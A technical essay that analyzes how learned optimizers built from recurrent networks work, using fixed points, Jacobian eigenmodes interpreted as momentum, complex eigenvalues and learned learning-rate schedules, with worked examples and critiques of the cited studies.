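Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem in support of the method. The theorem states that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. It doesn't give the size of the region where this holds. It also doesn't guarantee that the rates match, so a system that multiplies displacements by 0.9 at each step counts as equivalent to one that multiplies them by 0.5. Ideal line attractors are excluded because they have an eigenvalue of 1, though Smith and colleagues note that this exclusion has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. Researchers still have to measure the accuracy of the approximation in each network.

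Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested the linear approximation on their sentiment LSTM. At every step, they used the approximation at the nearest fixed point to predict the next state from the true current one, and found an error of about 10% of the size of the whole state. If the state usually moves by less than 10% in a step, predicting no movement would do just as well, so the error needs to be compared with how far the state usually moves.

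When the linear model ran on its own predictions, errors built up and its trajectories diverged from the LSTM's. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original. However, a linear model trained on the task from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized network's poor performance came from approximation errors rather than a limit of linear systems. A learned optimizer's linearization might likewise perform badly even where another linear rule would perform well.

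Using many fixed points improves the linear approximation. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of its last two input pulses, then replaced it with a sequence of linear systems, each computed around the closest of 2,000 slow points. The linear systems reproduced how the network stores a new pulse (typical error about 0.08) much better than how it moves the previous pulse to its new place in memory (about 0.27). The pulses were mostly between −1 and 1.

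Smith and colleagues address the accumulating errors by training the recurrent network together with a switching linear model, which has its own state and changes its linear rule as that state moves. At each step, an auxiliary network outputs a point to linearize around, and the linear model applies the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point. The training loss combines both models' error on the task with penalties for chosen points that are not fixed points and for distance between the two models' states. On a three-bit memory task like Sussillo and Barak's, the linear model simulated whole trials on its own with much less error than the standard method had when predicting single steps.

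A drawback of joint training is that it can change the network under study. An ordinary GRU solved the memory task with stable fixed points and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU used eight fixed points with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, and the same change occurred when joint training started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. On a task of adding up one of two input streams, joint training made no dramatic difference.

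This makes the technique useful for building an optimizer that people can analyze, but poor for finding out how an existing one works. To study an existing optimizer, one could freeze its weights and train only the auxiliary network. If the switching linear model still failed to follow the optimizer over whole runs, that would be evidence that the optimizer does not work through a series of linear mechanisms.

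### Changing gradients and early steps

A fixed point of a learned optimizer is defined for a constant gradient, which almost never occurs in practice. Sussillo and Barak kept the input constant during their searches and left changing inputs as an extension. One of their examples suggests that the linear approximation can be informative even when the network is far from a fixed point. They trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input that selected the frequency. The states circled far from the fixed points, but the eigenvalues there predicted the frequencies well. They also checked that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 trajectories. The same ratio can be measured in a learned optimizer to check whether a state is too far from a fixed point for the approximation to be useful.

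*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the fixed point with a moving reference. It starts from a fixed point without input and calculates the path that this point becomes under a small, changing input, using a series in the input's strength up to the third order. Applied to Adam's memories, the first order would give m and the second order would give s, which the linear approximation at zero gradient loses. The division by √s would remain a problem because the square root has no such series around zero. The series also assumes weak inputs, whereas Rosenbrock gradients run into the thousands.

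The early part of a run is a more serious problem for fixed-point analysis of learned optimizers. The first steps count most in the meta-objective, but the shrinking variance in the 2020 study shows only that the states eventually reach a fixed point. On linear regression and MNIST, the starting state isn't a fixed point even when the gradient is zero, and the drift away from it produces a learning-rate schedule. The analysis is therefore most reliable late in the run, when the least improvement remains to be made.

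One can linearize at any state along a run by keeping the leftover drift as a constant term. The Jacobian then differs from step to step, so its eigenvalues no longer translate into a single decay rate. But the exact influence of an earlier gradient is still easy to calculate. With later gradients held fixed, a small change in the gradient at step j alters the update at step k by

w·J(k)·J(k−1)···J(j+1)·b(j)

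per unit of change. Comparing this with the value from the fixed point, w·Jᵏ⁻ʲ·b, would show at which step the simple description becomes accurate. If they agreed from step 10, the fixed point would describe nearly the whole run. If they agreed only from step 100, it would leave out most of the steps that determine the score.

### Growth that eigenvalues don't show

Even in an exactly linear system, eigenvalues describe only the long-run behavior. Consider a state with two entries, in which each entry halves at every step but the second also adds ten times its value to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the first entry starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first is 10 after one step, still 10 after two, and stays above 1 through the seventh. Based on the eigenvalues alone, one would expect less than 1% of the signal to remain after seven steps.

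*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that networks can use such growth as memory. Its linear networks receive a number and have to reproduce it after a delay. With a penalty on large weights, the best solution holds the number in one persistent eigenmode. With a penalty on activity instead, the best solutions pass the signal along a chain of directions that amplify it just in time for the readout. In those networks, the directions with the most activity are not the ones that most influence the output. Plots of principal components, which the 2020 study uses to display its fixed points, show the directions in which the states vary most, so they can miss the directions that most influence the output.

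Ordinary training favours the solution that is easier to interpret. Qian and Pehlevan prove, under some assumptions, that gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution close to the single persistent eigenmode. An investigator can also avoid the problem by calculating w·Jᵏ·b directly for each k, because this includes any temporary growth.

### Differences between separately trained networks

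Two optimizers trained for the same task might work in different ways, and studies of recurrent networks disagree on how common this is. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, concludes that the weights differ widely between networks but the arrangement of the fixed points stays the same. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that on several tasks, networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions. Even in the sentiment study, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews developed an unstable oscillation that the other networks lacked.

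The largest measurement suggests that both can be right, depending on the task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, usually 50 at a time from different initial weights. As the tasks became more complex, the networks' dynamics became more alike, even though their weights grew further apart. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. If this carries over to learned optimizers, the dynamics of those trained on simple problems such as Rosenbrock should vary more than the dynamics of those trained on MNIST. Training fifty optimizers per task and comparing their fixed points would test this, and is feasible because meta-training takes only a few hours on one core.

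Networks trained on the same task can all reach the same solution even when others would work as well. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 used line attractors. The researchers then trained more networks, adding a penalty when an ordinary network's activity could be linearly reconstructed from the new network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but they kept the running total in oscillating activity, without fixed-point attractors. Some even did better than the ordinary networks under difficult conditions not seen in training. The task therefore doesn't require a line attractor, although ordinary training reliably produces one. Similarly, if fifty learned optimizers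 all had the same fixed points, this would show what meta-training tends to find, but other equally good optimizers could still work differently.

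## Momentum as an eigenvalue

An eigenmode with a positive real eigenvalue below 1 decays as the velocity in momentum does, with the eigenvalue in the role of β. Maheswaranathan and colleagues show that if the readout is linear, the linear approximation of a learned optimizer is a sum of momentum rules, one per eigenmode. A 256-unit GRU therefore has 256 candidate values of β, and the difficult part is finding out which of them affect the parameters.

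### The derivation

The starting point is the linear approximation around a fixed point h* at zero gradient:

h(k+1) − h* ≈ J·(h(k) − h*) + b·g(k)

Here every entry of the new state can depend on every entry of the old one. A change of coordinates removes this mixing. Let rⱼ and ℓⱼ be the right and left eigenvectors of J for the eigenvalue βⱼ, scaled so that ℓⱼ·rⱼ = 1. The coordinate cⱼ(k) = ℓⱼ·(h(k) − h*) measures how far the state lies from the fixed point along rⱼ. Multiplying both sides by ℓⱼ, and using ℓⱼ·J = βⱼℓⱼ, gives

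cⱼ(k+1) = βⱼ·cⱼ(k) + (ℓⱼ·b)·g(k)

No other coordinate appears in this equation, so each mode runs on its own. The readout turns a displacement cⱼ into a parameter change of (w·rⱼ)cⱼ. If vⱼ stands for that change, then

vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼ·vⱼ(k) − αⱼ·g(k), with αⱼ = −(w·rⱼ)(ℓⱼ·b)

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h* + v₁(k+1) + v₂(k+1) + ... + v_N(k+1)

Each vⱼ follows the momentum rule, with its own β and learning rate. The parameter moves by the sum of the N velocities plus a constant, w·h*. This constant is the step the optimizer would keep taking at rest with zero gradient, so it should be close to zero in a good optimizer.

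*Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* measures vⱼ from zero instead of from the fixed point and stops before the readout, which gives vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼvⱼ(k) + αⱼg(k) + constant. One line of the derivation has a sign error. It reads v* + βⱼ(vⱼ(k) + v*), but the bracket should be vⱼ(k) − v*. When the gradient is zero, a state at the fixed point has to stay there, as it does with the minus sign. With the plus sign and β = 0.9, it would jump to 2.8v*. The error changes only the constant, so it doesn't affect the eigenvalues or the conclusion.

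Leaving out the readout matters more. The αⱼ in the appendix is only the input projection ℓⱼ·b, so its size depends on the length chosen for ℓⱼ. Doubling ℓⱼ doubles αⱼ without changing the optimizer. The product (w·rⱼ)(ℓⱼ·b) doesn't depend on this choice, because rⱼ must be halved when ℓⱼ is doubled.

The derivation also assumes that J has a full set of eigenvectors, as almost every matrix does. The two-entry system in the previous section, where a signal grew tenfold before fading, is an exception. Its response contains a term proportional to k·βᵏ, which no sum of momentum rules produces.

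### An optimizer with two units

A small example shows why an eigenvalue alone doesn't identify momentum. Take an optimizer with two units, a fixed point at (0, 0), and

J = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]], b = (1, 0), w = (−0.01, −0.01)

At each step, each of the two units keeps 70% of its value and adds 20% of the other's. The gradient enters only unit 1. The readout adds the two units and multiplies the sum by −0.01. The table shows how the system responds to a single gradient of 1 followed by zero gradients.

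| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.009 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.0081 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.302 | 0.729 | 0.125 | −0.00729 |

The sum of the two units shrinks by exactly 10% per step, and their difference shrinks by half. These are the two eigenmodes, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Neither unit alone looks like a velocity, since unit 1 fades at an uneven rate and unit 2 grows for a while without any new gradient.

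The update depends only on the sum, so this optimizer is exactly momentum with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. The second mode receives the gradient as strongly as the first, but the readout weights cancel along (1, −1), so the second mode has a learning rate of zero and never affects the parameter.

Changing b and w while leaving J alone produces quite different optimizers:

| Input b | Readout w | α of the 0.9 mode | α of the 0.5 mode | Total movement after one gradient of 1 |
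|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0) | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.06 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −0.01) | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.04 |
| (1, −1) | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five have the same eigenvalues. The second is momentum with β = 0.5, and the third mixes both timescales. In the fourth, the two modes cancel at the first step, so the parameter first moves one step after the gradient arrives. The fifth never moves the parameter, because its gradient enters only the mode that the readout does not use.

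The first three also have the same effective learning rate, 0.01, because the slope of the update function at the fixed point is the sum of the modes' learning rates. We need both projections to distinguish these three, because neither the update function at one state nor the list of eigenvalues is enough.

### A GRU that became momentum

The researchers' clearest case is an optimizer they came across while training on linear regression. It behaved and performed almost exactly like momentum. Each test problem had five parameters, and the states for all five ended at the same fixed point. A single principal component explained nearly all the variation in the state. Moving the state along that component shifted the update function up or down, as changing the velocity does in momentum.

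At the fixed point, one eigenvalue stood apart from the rest, and its mode also had a large learning rate. This eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best β and α that the researchers had found by tuning momentum directly, an optimum they could also derive analytically. They then ran the dynamics along this mode alone, using only these two values, and the result matched the behaviour of the full nonlinear optimizer, a GRU, almost exactly.

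An optimal β exists because a bowl with unequal curvatures makes conflicting demands. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a single bowl with a known κ, momentum eventually converges fastest at

β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²

The formula gives a β of 0.67 when κ is 100 and 0.88 when κ is 1,000. The regression task mixes bowls with different condition numbers, and the score is the average loss over 200 steps, so the best β for the task is a compromise and need not equal the formula's value for any one bowl.

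Meta-training and the random search over momentum settings minimize the same score. Once the GRU acts as a linear system with one mode, it has only α and β left to adjust, so successful meta-training should bring them to the same optimum as the search. The match with the tuned values therefore mainly confirms that the extracted α and β are correct. The more informative result is that meta-training turned a GRU into a linear system with one active mode, since nothing in the architecture requires this.

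The researchers also tracked the fixed point's Jacobian over about 5,000 iterations of meta-training, starting from the initial weights. They converted every eigenmode into a learning rate and a momentum value, and plotted the path of the top mode against the analytic optimum. This helps separate what the network learned in meta-training from what was already present in its random initial weights, which a snapshot of the finished network can't do.

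With further meta-training, this optimizer began to outperform momentum. Better values of α and β can't explain the gain, because the optimizer's values were already the best for this task. The gain must come from something a single fixed mode lacks, such as a second timescale, a response that flattens for large gradients, or a learning rate that changes during the run. The near-perfect replacement by one mode therefore applies to the earlier, weaker optimizer, while the main results concern the stronger one.

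### The modes on the four tasks

The best-performing optimizers for regression, Rosenbrock and two moons share a momentum mechanism. Near each optimizer's fixed point, the slow points lie roughly along a line, and moving the state along that line shifts the update function vertically. The linear approximation implies the same shift, because a displacement c along rⱼ adds βⱼ(w·rⱼ)c to the update for every gradient. For the regression optimizer, the researchers plot this line using the second and fourth principal components, so momentum did not appear along the direction in which the states varied most.

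The 2020 version of the study reports a single dominant eigenmode on these tasks. The appendix to the published version describes "one or two modes that seem responsible for the dynamics". GRUs with 64 and 128 units showed similar mechanisms, so the finding doesn't depend on using 256 units.

The count of "one or two" modes depends partly on how the modes are ranked. The researchers colour each eigenvalue by its learning rate, which measures how strongly the mode responds immediately to a gradient. Over time, a single gradient of 1 moves the parameter by αⱼ/(1 − βⱼ) through mode j. A mode with α = 0.01 and β = 0.9 contributes 0.1 in total, and so does one with α = 0.001 and β = 0.99. The second would look ten times weaker on a plot of learning rates, although it delivers 87% of its total within a 200-step run. Ranking the modes by both learning rate and total contribution would show whether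 the count leaves out such a slow mode.

Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already hand-designed an optimizer with several velocities. Their method, *Aggregated Momentum*, updates every velocity with the same gradient, gives each its own β, and moves the parameters by the average velocity. The default values of β are 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Under a constant gradient, these velocities level off at 1, 10 and 100 times the size of the gradient, so the average step grows to 37 times the gradient-descent step.

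Combining velocities with different values of β damps the oscillation that a large β causes when the parameters overshoot a minimum. The velocity with a large β keeps pushing the parameters outward for many steps after the gradient has changed sign, but one with a smaller β reverses sooner and counteracts it. The large β still provides speed along shallow, steady slopes.

Lucas and colleagues compared convergence on quadratic functions with condition numbers from 10 to 10 million. As the condition number varied, the convergence rate of aggregated momentum moved smoothly between those of momentum with β = 0.9 and β = 0.99. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on MNIST. The average test loss was 2.96 with aggregated momentum, 3.13 with Nesterov's method, 3.45 with classical momentum and 3.72 with Adam.

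They also proved that Nesterov's method is a special case with two velocities, if one compares the methods at suitably shifted parameter values. One velocity has an eigenvalue of 0 and a learning rate of α, and the other has an eigenvalue of β and a learning rate of βα. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0 has no memory, so it is a plain gradient-descent step. Someone who keeps only the slow mode when reading a GRU's eigenvalues, and discards those near zero, could therefore mistake Nesterov's method for ordinary momentum.

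In the MNIST optimizer, the researchers found several modes with large learning rates instead of one dominant mode. They computed the Jacobian at one of the approximate fixed points on the line where the states come to rest, and report similar results at the other points. When they plotted the update function along the top four eigenvectors, the curve shifted vertically along the second, third and fourth, as it does in momentum. They interpret this as momentum with several timescales.

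The optimizer may use more modes on MNIST for the same reason that aggregated momentum uses several values of β. A network's loss has both steep and shallow directions, and no single β suits all of them. But the regression losses did too, and one or two modes were enough there. Noise in the MNIST gradients might also require different timescales than curvature does. Meta-training on noiseless regression problems with a much wider range of condition numbers would help separate these explanations. If the number of active modes grew, curvature could be the cause.

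Moving along the first eigenvector of the MNIST optimizer changed the slope of the update function, not its height. This mode has an eigenvalue close to 1 and runs along the line of fixed points. At every fixed point, the optimizer should leave the parameter unchanged when the gradient is zero, so w·h* must be near zero along the whole line, and therefore w·r₁ must be too. With the readout included, the mode's learning rate is then close to zero, yet the researchers count it among the modes with large learning rates. That would make sense if the plotted values contained only the input projection, as the formula in the appendix implies. But then the match between the extracted and tuned learning rates on regression would be a coincidence of scale. It is unclear whether the plotted values include the readout.

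Either way, the first mode is not momentum. In the linear approximation, the slope of the update function is a constant, w·b, so displacing the state cannot change it. The mode acts through a product of state and gradient, which linearization discards.

### Complex eigenvalues

The researchers plot the eigenvalues in the complex plane and describe their magnitudes as momentum timescales. This is correct for positive real eigenvalues, but a complex eigenvalue of the same magnitude corresponds to a memory that oscillates as it fades, so the optimizer uses old gradients differently.

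Write a complex pair as ρ·e^(±iθ), where ρ is the magnitude and θ the angle. Together, the two modes weight the gradient from k steps ago by a multiple of

ρᵏ·cos(kθ + φ)

where the phase φ depends on the input and readout projections. Ordinary momentum is the case θ = φ = 0. All its weights are positive, so old gradients always push in the direction in which they pointed when they arrived. When θ isn't zero, the cosine changes sign, and the optimizer first adds a gradient and later subtracts it.

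*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) introduces this behaviour deliberately. It gives momentum a complex β and moves the parameters by the real part of the velocity. In one of its settings, β = 0.9·e^(iπ/8) and φ = 0, so a gradient's weight in the update is zero four steps after it arrives and −0.43 after eight. Under a constant gradient, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the steps settle at about 1.15 times the gradient-descent step, compared with ten times for a real β of 0.9. Although |β| is the same in both cases, the complex version has almost none of the acceleration for which people use momentum.

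The method needs no complex arithmetic. Two ordinary memories, a and b̃, do the same job:

a(k+1) = 0.83·a(k) − 0.34·b̃(k) − g(k)

b̃(k+1) = 0.34·a(k) + 0.83·b̃(k)

This resembles the two-unit example, in which each unit raised the other and the eigenvalues were real. Here, though, the connections have opposite signs, with a raising b̃ and b̃ lowering a, so the pair rotates. A GRU can easily learn such connections.

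Subtracting old gradients is useful in games, such as training an image generator against a network trained to detect its fakes. Each player's step changes the other's loss, and the parameters can circle a solution without reaching it. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* proves that complex momentum can converge in purely adversarial games with simultaneous updates, while ordinary momentum with a real β does not. In ordinary minimization, the matrix of second derivatives has real eigenvalues and classical momentum works well, so there is less reason to expect a learned optimizer to need complex modes.

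Oscillating parameters are not evidence of such modes. *Why Momentum Really Works* points out that ordinary momentum "creates its own oscillations", because the velocity carries the parameters past the minimum and the gradient then pulls them back. Those oscillations depend on the gradient changing as the parameters move. The Jacobian J describes the optimizer with the gradient held constant, so a complex eigenvalue of J means that the optimizer's memory would oscillate even if the gradient never changed.

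An investigator has to report both the angle and the magnitude of the eigenvalue for each important mode. This includes real eigenvalues, because they can be negative. With β = −0.9, the optimizer alternates between adding and subtracting past gradients, and a constant gradient produces steps only about half as long as those of gradient descent.

### Does linearization guarantee momentum?

The derivation doesn't require the optimizer to be trained. It requires a transition that is differentiable at the fixed point, a linear readout, and a Jacobian with a full set of eigenvectors. Almost any recurrent network with a linear readout meets these conditions, including one with random weights. The description of a learned optimizer as momentum with N timescales near its fixed point is therefore a consequence of the method, and a description of the same form would apply to an optimizer that had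 learned nothing.

Slow modes are not proof of learning either. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) calculates the Jacobian eigenvalues of large GRUs with random weights. When the state rests at zero, the eigenvalues evenly fill a disk in the complex plane. The disk's centre is z, the fraction of the old state that the update gate keeps, and its radius is (1 − z)·r·a, where r is the value of the reset gate and a sets the size of the random recurrent weights.

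With both gates at one half and a = 1, the disk is centred on 0.5 with a radius of 0.25. The slowest modes then have eigenvalues of about 0.75 and decay by half in 2.4 steps. Raising z to 0.9 with a constant offset in the update gate moves the centre to 0.9 and shrinks the radius to 0.05, so every mode has a magnitude of at least about 0.85 before training. Can and colleagues found that, away from the zero state, stronger random weights into the update gate can bring many eigenvalues close to 1.

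But the calculation also shows that the method can describe a network as a sum of momentum rules, with complex coefficients, even when the network would be a poor optimizer. By a standard result on random matrices, a random network of 256 units has about 13 real eigenvalues on average. The other 243 or so are complex and describe oscillating memories. No single eigenvalue stands apart from the disk. The readout weights are also random, so the optimizer is as likely to move up the slope as down it.

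In the momentum-like optimizer for regression, by contrast, a single eigenvalue was separate from the bulk. It had to be real, because complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs. Neither the architecture nor the algebra requires such a mode to exist or to have the best settings for the task.

The evidence is weaker for the optimizers that beat momentum. The number and size of their prominent modes are not guaranteed in advance, so they are some evidence of what meta-training produced. But a prominent mode at the fixed point can coexist with many other mechanisms. Adam, for example, has a momentum mode at zero gradient, but it also divides its updates by a running estimate of gradient size.

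A comparison with untrained networks would make the claim more precise. For many GRUs with different random initial weights, one could calculate the response w·Jᵏ·b for each k before and after meta-training, and count the modes needed to reproduce it to within, say, 1% over 200 steps. If one or two modes were enough only after training, meta-training would have simplified the memory. If the untrained networks needed equally few, the small number would come from the architecture, and only the values of α and β would be learned.

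## How the effective learning rate changes: schedules, gradient size and layers

The linear approximation around a fixed point gives a learned optimizer one effective learning rate, the constant w·b. In the trained networks, however, the slope of the update function varies. At a state h, the effective learning rate is

η(h) = |w·∂F/∂g|, with the derivative evaluated at state h and g = 0

For a given network, the effective learning rate can change only if the state h changes. The state can drift over successive steps even when the gradient is zero, and nonzero gradients also change it. In the GRUs of the 2020 study, a parameter's layer can affect the rate only indirectly, because the only input is the parameter's own gradient. Time, gradient size and layer therefore need different tests, even though all three act through h.

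### A clock in the optimizer state

If the gradient is zero, a good optimizer leaves the parameter where it is, so the update w·h has to stay at zero. This constrains the 256-dimensional state h in only one direction, so the state can still drift in the other 255 without moving the parameter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that learned optimizers implement learning-rate schedules through this drift. If the learned starting state isn't a fixed point, the state drifts from it towards one, and its position along the way depends on how many steps have passed.

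A small invented example shows how such a clock can control the learning rate. Let p and q both start at 1. At each step p keeps 98% of its value and q keeps 90%, whatever the gradient. A velocity v then follows

v(k+1) = 0.9·v(k) − α·(p(k) − q(k))·g(k)

and the readout picks out v alone. With zero gradients, v stays at zero and the parameter doesn't move, but the factor p − q rises from 0 to 0.55 after 19 steps, then falls to 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 200. This is a warm-up followed by a decay. A GRU can form similar products because its gates multiply other quantities.

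The momentum analysis would miss both p and q, because no gradient enters them, the readout doesn't use them, and they act only by multiplying the gradient. The step counter in Adam's bias correction is also a clock of this kind.

### The schedules on the four tasks

To measure the schedules, the researchers started each optimizer at its learned initial state, gave it zero gradients for 200 steps, and computed the slope of the update function along the way. The effective learning rate rose and then fell on linear regression and MNIST, but they saw no clear schedule on Rosenbrock and two moons.

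No obvious property of the tasks explains this split. Sampling noise is a common reason to decay the learning rate, but the regression task has no sampling noise. A need for schedules in neural networks can't explain the split either, because two moons trains a neural network and regression doesn't. The researchers plot the schedule of only one optimizer for each task, so the split could come from differences between training runs.

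The warm-up on regression is odd because the best schedule computed for a linear regression problem has none. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) found that schedule by individually optimizing all 1,000 learning rates of a 1,000-step run. The learning rate stayed high and nearly flat for most of the run, then dropped sharply at the end. The high rate makes the steep directions temporarily unstable but speeds up progress in the shallow ones, and the final drop lets the steep directions settle.

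They also searched for good schedules on two neural-network tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 images and modeling WikiText-103 text. On these tasks the best schedules did warm up, for 10% to 30% of the run, and then decayed more gently, even in a family of curves that allows warm-up and decay without imposing them. The schedule learned on MNIST fits this pattern, but the one learned on regression doesn't, and neither does the lack of a schedule on two moons.

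The regression comparison isn't exact. Naganuma and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with noisy batches and minimized the final loss, while the GRU has momentum, receives noiseless gradients and is scored on its average loss over all 200 steps. But scoring on average loss seems to favor large first steps, which makes a slow start harder to explain. Gradients on these bowls are usually largest at the start, so a starting state with a low learning rate may serve to prevent a first step that is far too long.

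The warm-up may also look different on a real problem, where gradients affect the state from step 1. They may move the state along its path faster or slower, or push it off the path. Measuring η(h) during real runs would show how closely the learning rate follows the zero-gradient schedule. To test whether the warm-up is useful, one could run the optimizer on zero gradients for 20 steps before giving it the test problem, so that it starts with the warm-up partly or fully complete. If its average loss stayed the same or improved, the warm-up would be a by-product of the learned starting state.

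### Optimizers with time as an input

The GRU's learning-rate schedule depends on the number of steps taken. It ends once the state reaches the fixed point, so in a 2,000-step run the warm-up would still happen in the first few dozen steps, and the learning rate would then stop changing with time. VeLO, a large general-purpose learned optimizer, instead receives the fraction of training completed. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) supply this fraction as nine numbers of the form tanh(10(t/T − s)), where t is the current step, T is the planned length of the run, and s takes nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. Each number rises from about −1 to about 1 as training passes the fraction s.

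Metz and colleagues trained the same two networks with planned lengths, T, between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Each time, the loss fell steeply just before the planned end. This is stronger evidence than the GRU's zero-gradient schedule, because they varied T, the suspected cause, and the timing of the drop changed with it.

The researchers also recorded the average size of VeLO's steps in each tensor, an array of parameters such as the weights or biases of one layer. On a small image classifier and a five-layer Transformer, the steps grew rapidly, shrank rapidly, then grew slowly until near the end, when they shrank again. The warm-up and final decay resemble common practice, but the slow rise was new to the researchers.

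The meta-objective may explain that rise. VeLO is scored only on the final loss, so large steps in the middle of a run don't hurt its score as long as the last steps bring the loss back down. The optimal regression schedule of Naganuma and colleagues works the same way. The GRUs are scored on the average loss, so a high loss in the middle counts against them. Meta-training VeLO's architecture on the average loss would show whether the slow rise goes away.

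The size of a step depends on the gradient and the stored momentum as well as the effective learning rate. Adam and momentum took fairly steady steps on the same problems, though, so shrinking gradients alone are unlikely to explain VeLO's pattern. VeLO can also adjust its steps in response to the loss as well as to time. It normally receives the training loss, but when Metz and colleagues gave it the validation loss (the error on data held out from training) instead, it took smaller steps once that loss began to rise.

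Conditioning on T causes problems when a run continues past its planned end. Metz and colleagues split 20,000-step runs into two parts on 620 tasks and compared four ways of starting the second part. Letting the step count run past T, which never happened in meta-training, gave the worst final loss on 52% of the tasks. Resetting the optimizer completely often made the loss jump, presumably because the early part of the schedule suits random parameters rather than trained ones. Keeping the optimizer's state and raising T to the new total was the best of the four on 49% of the tasks, but it did worse than a single uninterrupted run in 54% of the comparisons.

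The effective learning rate can decay without a planned end to training. *Schedule-Free SGD*, a hand-designed method that *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reviews, updates one copy of the parameters with steps of constant size and returns a running average of that copy's positions. At step t, the newest position makes up about 1/t of the average, so the returned parameters respond less and less to each new gradient. This slowdown continues indefinitely, whereas a GRU's drift towards an attracting fixed point shrinks by a fixed proportion each step.

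### Removing and adding schedules

In a GRU, the same state carries the schedule and everything else, so researchers can't simply delete the schedule. They can in Celo (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025), an optimizer that consists of a learned update rule and a separate small recurrent network, the scheduler. At each step, the scheduler takes the progress of the run and features of the loss as inputs and outputs one positive number that multiplies every update. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the update rule first, froze it, and then trained the scheduler.

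The learned optimizer Celo's score on 17 unfamiliar tasks is the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by Celo's final loss, averaged over the middle half of the results. A score above 1 means Celo beat the best tuned Adam run. Celo's learned update rule scored 0.99 alone and 1.20 with the learned scheduler. Adam with the same kind of scheduler scored 1.06. The learned schedules began with a warm-up and then alternated between rises and decays.

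The scheduler clearly helps, but the gain from 0.99 to 1.20 mixes two effects, because a scheduler both sets the overall step size for each task and changes the step size over the run. Naganuma and colleagues found that the overall level, the base learning rate, matters much more than the exact shape of the schedule, as long as the schedule has both a warm-up and a decay. To separate the two effects in Celo, one could replace the scheduler's output with its average over each run. If the score stayed near 1.20, the gain would come from choosing a good level, not from changing it over time. In the later Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues let the user set the step size, and they blame the learned scheduler for Celo's failure to generalize to large tasks.

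*PyLO* reports the opposite experiment, adding a schedule to optimizers that have already finished meta-training. It does this for VeLO and for μLO, a smaller optimizer meta-trained on runs of only 1,000 steps. The schedule is a cosine decay, which multiplies the updates by a factor that falls from a tuned maximum along half a cosine wave.

Without the schedule, μLO diverged after 65,000 steps of training an image classifier on ImageNet, and the classifier's accuracy peaked at 62%. With the schedule, μLO completed all 150,000 steps and the classifier reached 71%. The schedule also improved μLO's results on language modeling. It hardly changed VeLO's results on ImageNet, although some settings of the schedule improved them on language modeling.

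These results fit the idea that VeLO already contains a suitable decay and that μLO lacks one for such long runs. But a cosine decay also halves the average multiplier compared with holding it at its maximum. Smaller steps alone might have kept μLO stable, so the ImageNet experiment needs a comparison with a tuned constant multiplier. Similarly, adding a schedule may have made little difference to VeLO because it already has a good one, or because many schedules work about equally well on that task.

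### The S-shaped curve

The schedules come from running an optimizer with zero gradients. To study the effect of gradient size, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at each of many nonzero values and searched for the corresponding fixed point. On regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, the fixed points formed an S-shaped curve in a plane of two principal components. The fixed point for zero gradient lies in the middle of the curve, and large positive and negative gradients pull the state along opposite arms.

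They then computed the update function at points along the curve. The function became flatter towards the ends, so a parameter that keeps receiving large gradients gets a lower effective learning rate. This reduction takes several steps to develop because the state needs time to move towards an end of the curve, whereas clipping limits the response to a large gradient immediately.

On each task, the lowest learning rate on the curve seemed to match the best tuned learning rate for momentum. The researchers suggest that momentum needs a learning rate low enough to stay stable when it meets an occasional large gradient, while a learned optimizer can raise its learning rate when gradients are small. They think this partly explains why the learned optimizers perform better.

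That explanation works for Rosenbrock, where large gradients come from regions of high curvature, but not for a single regression problem. On a quadratic bowl, momentum is a linear system, so starting twice as far from the minimum doubles every gradient and step but doesn't affect whether the run converges. A learning rate that is safe for small gradients is therefore also safe for large ones. A large gradient may still be informative on regression, because it is some evidence that the parameter lies along a steep direction, where shorter steps are better.

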